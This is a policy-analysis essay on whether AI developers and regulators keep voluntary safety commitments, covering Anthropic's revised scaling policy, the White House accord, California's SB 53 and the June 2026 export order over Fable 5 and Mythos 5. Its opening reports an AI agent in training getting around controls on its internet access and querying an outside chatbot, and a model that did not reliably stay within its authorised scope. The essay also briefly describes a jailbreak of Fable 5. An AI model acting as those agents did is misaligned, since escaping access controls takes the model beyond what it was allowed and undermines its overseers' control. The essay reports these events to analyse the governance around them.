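OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in training got around controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.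 In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Companies had weakened their promises to pause, but one of them, OpenAI, then paused anyway. The old pledges, however, concerned models that reached a dangerous level of ability, while OpenAI was responding to particular failures of control. Still, a regulator that looked only at written pledges would have expected less restraint than OpenAI showed.

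OpenAI's August pause looks more like a response to exposure than a result of the promises it still had. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. OpenAI's general promises about safety were the same before and after the attack, but afterward the public knew about the danger, and so did OpenAI's managers, who may have been honestly shocked. The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI paused because it was embarrassed or because it had learned from the attack.

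The September pause is slightly better evidence of good faith. If OpenAI's account of what triggered it is right, the company acted on an event inside its own systems that outsiders might never have noticed. But by then journalists and officials were watching the company closely, and hiding a second incident would have been very risky.

Self-interest alone may explain the decision to shelve the model. Business customers don't want an agent that enters systems it has no permission to use, and a company that sells one can expect lawsuits. OpenAI already faced a class action over Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. Federal regulation was a weaker threat, because President Trump opposed new legislation and Congress was deadlocked. State law and the courts probably worried the companies more.

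A company can have several of these motives at once. The clearest test of a promise would be a case where a company kept it at real expense when nobody was watching and no customer cared, but almost by definition, outsiders rarely hear of such cases.

### The White House accord

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, in which each company agrees to:

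- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent board committee to oversee the work and receive the reports.

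Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is a weak commitment because a company that ignores it mainly risks its reputation and the goodwill of the White House, though that goodwill may be worth a lot to companies that depend on export licences and government contracts. The text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, which gives the signatories some reason to make the voluntary version look adequate.

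The accord also leaves the companies much discretion. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies are to develop standards together at regular meetings.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the companies added dates, which CNA took from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
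|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | formed the internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | put minimum standards for those controls in place |
| **31 January 2027 (an aim only)** | had the board committee meet to review compliance |

None of these dates had arrived by early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the companies will meet them. Anthropic and OpenAI may have a head start, because Anthropic already has METR's evaluators in its offices and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside organisations. However, an evaluator with a narrow task may not count as an auditor of a company's controls.

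Some of the deadlines will be better tests than others. A company can prove that it has hired an auditor by naming the firm. But it can claim to have minimum standards without showing them to anyone, and the companies largely decide what counts as the minimum. The end-of-January date for board committees to meet is only an aim, so a company that misses it can say it hasn't broken a promise.

### Which promises companies kept

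Companies could most often show that they had kept promises that were easy to keep or good for business. In the study by Wang and colleagues, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway, and all but Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate. Scores were lower for promises that gave outsiders access. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

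This fits the stage game, and it means that an average score can make a developer look more reliable than it is. If eight of its ten promises require no sacrifice and it keeps only those, it scores 80 per cent despite breaking both of the promises that did require one. A regulator would learn more from those two promises than from the other eight.

Promises to stop have the least evidence, because companies rewrote several of them before they were tested. The xAI case is one of the few in which a published number applied to a particular release, and xAI released the model. OpenAI, by contrast, did pause, but it's hard to count its pauses as promises kept without knowing which promise, if any, they fulfilled.

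A bigger weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Neither study would show much difference between a developer that protected its weights well and one that neglected to, if both kept quiet about it.

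Neither study shows that a promise changed anyone's behaviour. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same point as one that began testing because of its promise to the White House, and Wang and colleagues didn't score any companies that hadn't signed as a comparison group. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each promise and whether they changed their plans because of it, but none of the accord's four points requires such a report.

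## How can either side change course without breaking its word?

The companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so by publishing new policies, and no rule stopped them. A regulator can't sensibly forbid all such revisions, because frontier models change so fast that a two-year-old promise may rely on a test that every model now passes or a safeguard that a better one has replaced. If developers could never revise their promises, they would refuse to make many of them and would eventually break some that no longer made sense. But a promise doesn't bind a developer that is free to revise or drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

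Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified, but a company can withdraw a voluntary promise for any reason and may face no consequences if nobody is paying attention.

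Even a small revision can be hard to judge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required testing every three months. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but because the change followed a missed deadline, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the old interval was a bad rule.

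### Who decides that a promise may change?

A promise can allow for change in several ways, and with most of them somebody has to decide when the change is allowed.

| Device | Who decides that it applies | Can anyone else check? |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated trigger**, such as a dangerous ability | usually the developer, from its own tests | only with access to the model or the results |
| **Review date** | nobody, since the date is fixed | yes, though a review may be superficial |
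| **Expiry** | nobody, since the date is fixed | yes |
| **Notice period** | whoever wants the change | yes, by comparing two dates |
| **Outside approval** | the approving body | yes, if it publishes its decision |
| **Clause about rivals** | usually the developer, judging its competitors | rarely, because much of the evidence is inside other companies |
| **General discretion** | whoever holds it | no, because there is no condition to check |

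Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, relied on stated triggers, such as a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decided whether the company had shown that a model was safely below the threshold. If the company hadn't shown this, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This is a good default because unclear test results then lead to more safeguards. But outsiders saw only summaries, so they couldn't tell whether the evidence was convincing.

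A review date makes a developer reconsider a promise, but the developer may then leave it unchanged or weaken it. An expiry date is simpler and suits a promise about a single model that will soon be obsolete, but it weakens the incentive to comply, as a licence's end date does.

A notice period works well when the regulator can respond before the change takes effect. In the running example, suppose a developer has to keep the safeguard for one more period after announcing that it will drop it. The developer earns 6 in that period, and the regulator can then withdraw permission before the developer earns 10. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to publish changes before they took effect. Version 3.0 (2026) lets it publish them on the same day, so there may be no advance notice.

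The value of outside approval depends on how independent the approver is. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the Trust can demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but it still can't veto changes to the policy. Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so a company can't redefine profit in a bad year.

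Every policy needs some discretion, because its authors can't foresee everything. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Governments keep discretion too, as when the Commerce Department let data centres keep using their chips "until further notice". The more a promise depends on such clauses, the harder it is to hold its maker to it.

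### Putting a price on leaving

An escape clause allows a party to depart from a promise in stated circumstances or by accepting a stated penalty. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner examined these clauses in trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). A government that has promised low tariffs may later face strong pressure at home to protect an industry. Nobody can predict this pressure when governments sign the agreement, and foreign governments can't easily measure it when it comes. Without an escape clause, the government might abandon the agreement or refuse to sign it.

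An escape clause in a trade agreement lets a government raise tariffs for a while, accept a penalty, and then return to the agreement. The penalty has to be large enough that governments don't use the clause all the time, but small enough that a government under real pressure will accept it rather than abandon the agreement.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) applies similar reasoning to central banks. Politicians are tempted to allow inflation for short-term growth, so they may do better by delegating policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. But such a banker may do too little in a severe recession. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the banker, but it incurs a loss fixed in advance if it does. In normal times this loss outweighs the benefit of overruling, so the banker decides freely. In a severe shock, the banker gives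 way just enough to keep the government from overruling the decision, so the government never incurs the loss.

In the running example, dropping the safeguard for one period normally gains the developer 4. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that in one period in twenty an emergency raises the gain to 12. The regulator can see that the safeguard is gone, but only the developer can see whether there is an emergency. If the regulator charges a fee of 8 for each period without the safeguard, the developer would lose 4 overall by dropping it in ordinary times and gain 4 in an emergency, so it drops the safeguard only in an emergency. The regulator doesn't have to investigate, because a developer that invents an emergency loses money.

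Any fee between 4 and 12 has the same effect. At a fee of 3, the developer drops the safeguard in every period. At a fee of 13, it never uses the clause, so the result is the same as having no clause.

If a promise has no exit clause, one emergency can end the whole bargain. Suppose a developer has a discount factor δ of 0.6 and the regulator permanently withdraws permission after a breach. Future permission is worth about 9 to the developer today. That is more than the 4 it would gain from a breach in ordinary times but less than the 12 it would gain in an emergency, so it breaks its promise in the first emergency and loses its permission. If an exit clause let it depart from the promise for a payment of 8, it would pay rather than lose permission worth 9, and the bargain would continue.

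The regulator also benefits from the clause. It gets 5 in an ordinary period and 3 in an emergency, when the fee of 8 is added to its payoff of −5. If its discount factor is 0.9, the bargain is worth 49 to it with the clause and about 31 without.

### When the fee doesn't work

The fee works only if the regulator can collect it. A developer with a δ of 0.5 values its future permission at about 6, so in an emergency it would drop the safeguard and refuse to pay a fee of 8. The regulator could ask for a deposit or lower the fee. A fee of 5 would still deter the developer in ordinary times, but in an emergency the developer would pay it to keep its permission. A voluntary policy usually has no fee, so the only penalty for leaving is damage to the developer's reputation.

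The emergency must also be rare. Suppose competition raises the ordinary gain from dropping the safeguard from 4 to 9. The developer then drops the safeguard in every period, pays the fee of 8, and earns 7, more than the 6 it would earn by keeping its promise. The regulator collects the fee each time but no longer gets the safeguard. It could limit exits to emergencies again by raising the fee to 10, but only if it noticed that the ordinary gain had changed.

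Dropping the safeguard also harms everyone else. It lowers the regulator's payoff by 10, from 5 to −5, so a fee of 8 leaves the public 2 worse off each time. A fee of 10 would cover the harm, and the developer would still pay it in an emergency worth 12. But if the harm were 50, the developer would never pay enough to cover it, and the regulator shouldn't sell an exit. Importers can undo much of the damage when a tariff ends, but nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe afterwards. In an emergency, it would be better to stop using the most dangerous models than to use them without the safeguard.

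The developer's gain may also be a poor guide to whether leaving is good for the public. During a disease outbreak, for example, health officials might need answers that a biology safeguard blocks. A developer that gains only 1 from helping them won't pay a fee of 8 to do so. The regulator therefore needs the power to waive the fee, which means someone still has to check that the emergency is real.

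### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. It set out those procedures in AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. A footnote ruled out counting the effects of other companies' language models when deciding whether a model could move to a lower level, because a dangerous model elsewhere would not make Anthropic's own acceptable.

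Version 2.2, of May 2025, kept the promise and made it more specific. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed the third level of security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If it couldn't adequately protect a finished model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from users or delete its weights, though it expected to need these steps only rarely.

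But in another footnote, Anthropic had reserved the option to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In practice, version 3.0 defines these as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

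- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, or will be able to, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

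Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably when a developer is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic may then go ahead, but if its case for doing so depends heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk from other developers, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve its risk report. The report must also compare competitors' safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. The Trust can therefore veto this way of going ahead, although it can't veto changes to the policy.

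Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, was the policy's fifth version in less than five months. It says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but an outsider could rarely show that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

### Why Anthropic changed it, and whether it reneged

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to a combination of unclear tests, unfavourable politics and requirements that one company might be unable to meet. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

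Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND for an example of a requirement that a company can't meet alone. The report says that securing model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. An openly weaker promise at least lets outsiders see how weak it is.

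Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a further reason. Gallagher quotes him saying that the old framework created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But the defect he describes is real, because a company that judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred, and faces a ruinous pause if it has, has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't. One solution is to make the consequence milder, though another would have been to let someone else judge the trigger.

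A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic presented the old policy as unconditional. The commenter says that if Anthropic had meant to keep the promise only while others made equivalent ones, it could have said so. The footnote in version 2.2 partly answers this, since it had already made the promise conditional. But the footnote applied only once a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the general promise before the circumstances it had named as an excuse arose.

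The timing is also less suspicious than it first looks. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have meant a pause. In that case, the old policy required the third level of security, which Anthropic had introduced for relevant models in 2025, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks even though it had reported that the model had not crossed the threshold.

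Earlier revisions had also loosened rules shortly before they would have applied. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before it first trained a model that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and activated the third level's safeguards in May. That same month, it narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the relevant threats didn't depend on such people stealing a model. A company may well learn most about a rule just before applying it, but that is also when compliance becomes a burden.

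Anthropic didn't break its word in the narrow sense, because it followed its own procedure for changing the policy and had said in the first version that there would be updates. But it described those updates as defining higher levels and making "course corrections", which gave readers little reason to expect that it would remove the central promise.

Anthropic's motives seem mixed. Its doubts about testing reflect things it learned after 2023, which is a good reason to revise a promise. But according to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competition is a worse reason, because Anthropic had foreseen a race to the bottom in the 2023 footnote and promised not to use it as an excuse. For anyone who had relied on the promise to pause, the result was much the same as if Anthropic had reneged.

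In the terms of the example, Anthropic paid no fee, and competition had made the emergency normal. Its reputation suffered, but some of the damage fell on other companies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some observers now consider safety commitments from any AI lab worthless. If so, a developer that intends to keep its promises will find it harder to convince a regulator of that, even if it has never revised one.

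### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a system with high-risk abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

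OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's version 3.0 have opposite defaults. Under OpenAI's framework, the safeguards stay unless OpenAI can confirm that a rival is careless. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. Evidence about competitors is usually unclear, and unclear evidence keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but doesn't require Anthropic to delay, so OpenAI's clause is stricter as written.

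In practice the difference may be smaller, because OpenAI decides for itself whether it has confirmed what a rival did and whether the overall risk would rise. Outsiders could check that OpenAI had made an announcement, and perhaps compare published safeguards, but they would struggle to check its claims about another company's security or internal monitoring. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival has almost no safeguards.

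A regulator could take this judgement away from the developers. A developer could apply for relief when a rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards, and the regulator would inspect both companies before deciding. The developer would keep its safeguard in the meantime. The regulator could also act against the rival, which would remove the reason for relief.

### What SB 53 enforces

California's SB 53 gives legal force to the safety framework that a large developer publishes. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and the framework must explain how the developer decides when to update it. The developer can change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It doesn't need the state's approval for the change, and the law sets no test for whether the justification is good enough.

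The state therefore enforces whatever the framework says at the time. Under SB 53, xAI could have raised its dishonesty limit from 50 to 75 per cent, released the coding model that exceeded the old limit, and then published the new limit with an explanation. The attorney general would have a much better case if xAI had released the model without changing the limit. The law mainly punishes developers that break a commitment before revising it, though it also makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly.

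Developers can also choose which promises to put in the framework. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic confirms in version 3.0 of the policy that it addresses the law's requirements in separate documents. If Gallagher is right about the framework's contents, in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing anything that California would enforce.

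A company's lawyers understandably prefer a short document when every sentence may lead to a penalty. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises, without setting a minimum for what they must promise, gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 also covers some statements outside the official framework, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule by claiming to follow a voluntary policy while secretly violating it, but openly rewriting the policy would not break the rule.

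California could let developers strengthen their frameworks immediately but make them wait 90 days before weakening them. The weaker rules would apply only to models the company hadn't yet trained. With a 90-day wait, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would have taken effect on 25 May 2026, and the state would have had three months to object or to write the old promise into law. A developer facing an emergency could apply for a faster change.

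A withdrawn promise may also still count in a lawsuit. Wildeford explains that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers had adopted a safeguard, a developer that dropped it and then caused harm could struggle to show that it took reasonable care, whatever its current policy said. But if they all dropped the safeguard together, each could point to the others in its defence.

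## What keeps the regulator to the deal?

Regulators can revise their promises too, and a developer that has already paid for a model can't easily back out of the deal when they do. In the one-round game, the regulator had no reason to cheat a compliant developer. But a real regulator chooses how much to demand as well as whether to grant permission, and developers spend much of their money before that decision.

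### Why a sincere promise can fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can make a sincere promise and later want to break it, even if it has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government promises patents so that people will invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. In another, a government declares that it won't build flood defences on a flood plain, to discourage people from building houses there. If people build anyway, the government does best to protect them, and people who foresee this will build.

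A regulator of frontier AI may face both problems. A developer, like an inventor, can't recover what it has already spent, so the regulator can treat it worse afterwards without losing the investment. And if hospitals and ministries depend on a model, the regulator may be unable to let it fail, just as a government may be unable to leave a town on a flood plain unprotected. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government may do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best policy again each time.

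### After the money is spent

Economists call the first problem hold-up, which means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover. Suppose, with illustrative numbers again, that a developer must spend 15 on a model and its safeguards before it can get permission. The model then earns 6 a period for five periods and becomes obsolete. At a discount factor δ of 0.9, that income is worth about 24.6, so the developer goes ahead.

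Once the developer has spent the 15, the regulator demands an extra safeguard that costs the developer 5 a period and is worth 2 a period to the regulator. The developer can refuse and earn nothing, or accept and keep 1 a period, worth about 4.1 in total. It accepts, but it still loses almost 11 overall, so it would not have started if it had expected the demand.

If the regulator also has a δ of 0.9, the demand is worth about 8.2 to it. But if no developer ever invests again, the regulator loses 5 a period from the sixth period onwards, a loss of about 29.5 in present value. A patient regulator therefore leaves the terms alone. A regulator with a δ below about 0.78 makes the demand, and an official who expects to leave office soon may well have a δ below that. Frontier developers have some protection because their models become obsolete quickly and the regulator needs them to keep investing,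 while the owner of a pipeline that lasts 40 years has much less.

A new demand isn't hold-up if the regulator, given the same evidence, would have made it before the developer invested. For example, fresh evidence may show that a model is more dangerous than anyone thought, and so needs another safeguard. But outsiders rarely know what the regulator would have asked for.

### The penalty for being good at safety

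Soviet factory managers learned not to beat their production targets by much, because the planners would raise the targets the next year. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole modelled this "ratchet effect" in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). In their model, the planner doesn't know how productive a firm is, so it revises the firm's incentives after seeing what the firm produces, which gives a productive firm reason to hold back.

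A developer could do the same with safeguards. Suppose permission earns each developer 10 a period before the cost of a safeguard, which is 4 for most developers but 1 for a developer that has found a cheaper method. If the regulator notices this developer's low cost, it will impose a stricter rule that raises that cost to 6. Complying cheaply therefore earns the developer 9 now and 4 in every later period, which is worth 45 at a δ of 0.9. Complying as slowly and expensively as the others earns it 6 a period, which is worth 60, so it hides its cheaper method.

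Any developer with a δ above 0.6 would hide the cheap method. Patience usually helps the regulator because a patient developer values its future permission, but here it also gives the developer a reason to hide the method, since it cares more about the stricter rule to come. The regulator could promise not to change the rule for five periods, which would be just long enough to make disclosure worthwhile for a developer with a δ of 0.9. But once the regulator has seen the method, it will be tempted to break that promise.

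Paying the developer to reveal its costs can tempt a high-cost developer to lie, a problem Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole described in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988). In the example, a bonus of 15 would make up for the stricter rule. But a high-cost developer with a δ of 0.3 values ordinary permission at only about 8.6. It would rather pose as efficient, collect the bonus and one period's income, and quit before the stricter rule arrives. Laffont and Tirole call this "take the money and run". They also proved that if firms' costs can lie anywhere in a range, no first-period offer will get every firm to reveal its exact costs.

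Nobody has shown that frontier developers hide cheap safeguards, and if they did it would be hard to detect.

### Too important to suspend

The flood-plain problem favours the developer. A three-period suspension after a bad signal can deter a developer with a δ of 0.9 if the regulator always follows through, as the earlier calculations assumed. If the regulator sometimes lets a bad signal pass, the suspension deters that developer only if it expects to be suspended after at least 82 per cent of bad signals.

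A threat to suspend a model is harder for the regulator to carry out once the public depends on that model. Suppose the public gains 5 per period from a permitted model when it is new, and 25 once essential services run on it. In a three-period suspension, the public would then lose 75 instead of 15. A developer that foresees this can protect itself by getting its model into essential services quickly. California's budget already relies on AI investment, which gives the state a similar reason to be lenient with the whole industry.

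A regulator can reduce this dependence in advance by requiring essential services to keep a second model ready. Some customers may do this without being required to. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) suggests that companies buying AI services ask suppliers to show that they could switch to another model. The advice followed an 18-day episode in which the American government was quite willing to impose a suspension.

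### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

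On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the threat.

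The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence to export the models anywhere or to give any foreign national access, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The order didn't apply to Americans, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

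The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave The Information a similar account in October and added that the controls followed within two hours of the refusal. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, according to FOX Business in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came, so Michael's timing can be right only if he means a refusal later that afternoon.

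### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specifics, because he named a kind of danger but gave no facts about it. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

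According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials had also worried that some partners with legitimate access to Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked a global telecom's access without any threat of export controls.

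It was reasonable to take a jailbreak of this model seriously. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak gave every user of Fable 5 those abilities, the damage could be large and hard to undo.

Anthropic denied that this jailbreak did so. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small and older Haiku 4.5.

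If those results are right, the order took very little away from attackers. The tests are Anthropic's own, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. None of them could have known about any secret intelligence behind the order, so the government may have had a better case than it made.

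### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company could give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees. Semafor reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

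A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces Lutnick's list of three things Anthropic had agreed to do. Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day. The last two columns of the table contain a judgement about each one.

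| Undertaking | Who could notice a breach | Who could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| **Letter:** detect and address security risks in the models | government or outside testers, if a known jailbreak stays open | hardly anyone, as the quoted wording has no standard or deadline |
| **Letter:** work "diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models | the officials in the talks | nobody, since diligence is a matter of opinion |
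| **Letter:** inform the government of any malicious activity | Anthropic's staff, and sometimes a victim or an intelligence agency | the government, if it gets logs showing that Anthropic knew |
| **Post:** give early access to models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security | the government | the government, by comparing dates, unless the dispute is about which models count |
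| **Post:** quickly report significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards | the government, and whoever found the jailbreak | a researcher with a dated report, if the government confirms when it heard |
| **Post:** set up joint research teams and provide "significant" computing power | the agencies that use them | the agencies, if they get nothing at all |
| **Post:** work towards a shared industry standard | anyone, if no standard appears | nobody, because other companies may be to blame |

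Even the wording of the first undertaking is uncertain. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic promised to "detect" security risks, which a company can do without deterring them. But Ghaffary and Eastland, who saw the letter for Bloomberg, quote the word as "deter" in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

The government can observe compliance with most of the undertakings, but a court could not verify it, so the parties have something like a relational contract. It is lopsided because Anthropic can break it, but it is hard to see how the government could. None of the published extracts contains a promise by the Commerce Department, and the department can decide alone that circumstances have changed.

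### Where the leverage came from

The government had strong practical power to stop the models, but its legal authority to do so was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows the department to tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.

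Both provisions concern exports, and it isn't clear that answering a foreigner's question is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who types a prompt into Fable never sees its weights or source code. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software did not count as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) still considered the legal authority plausible.

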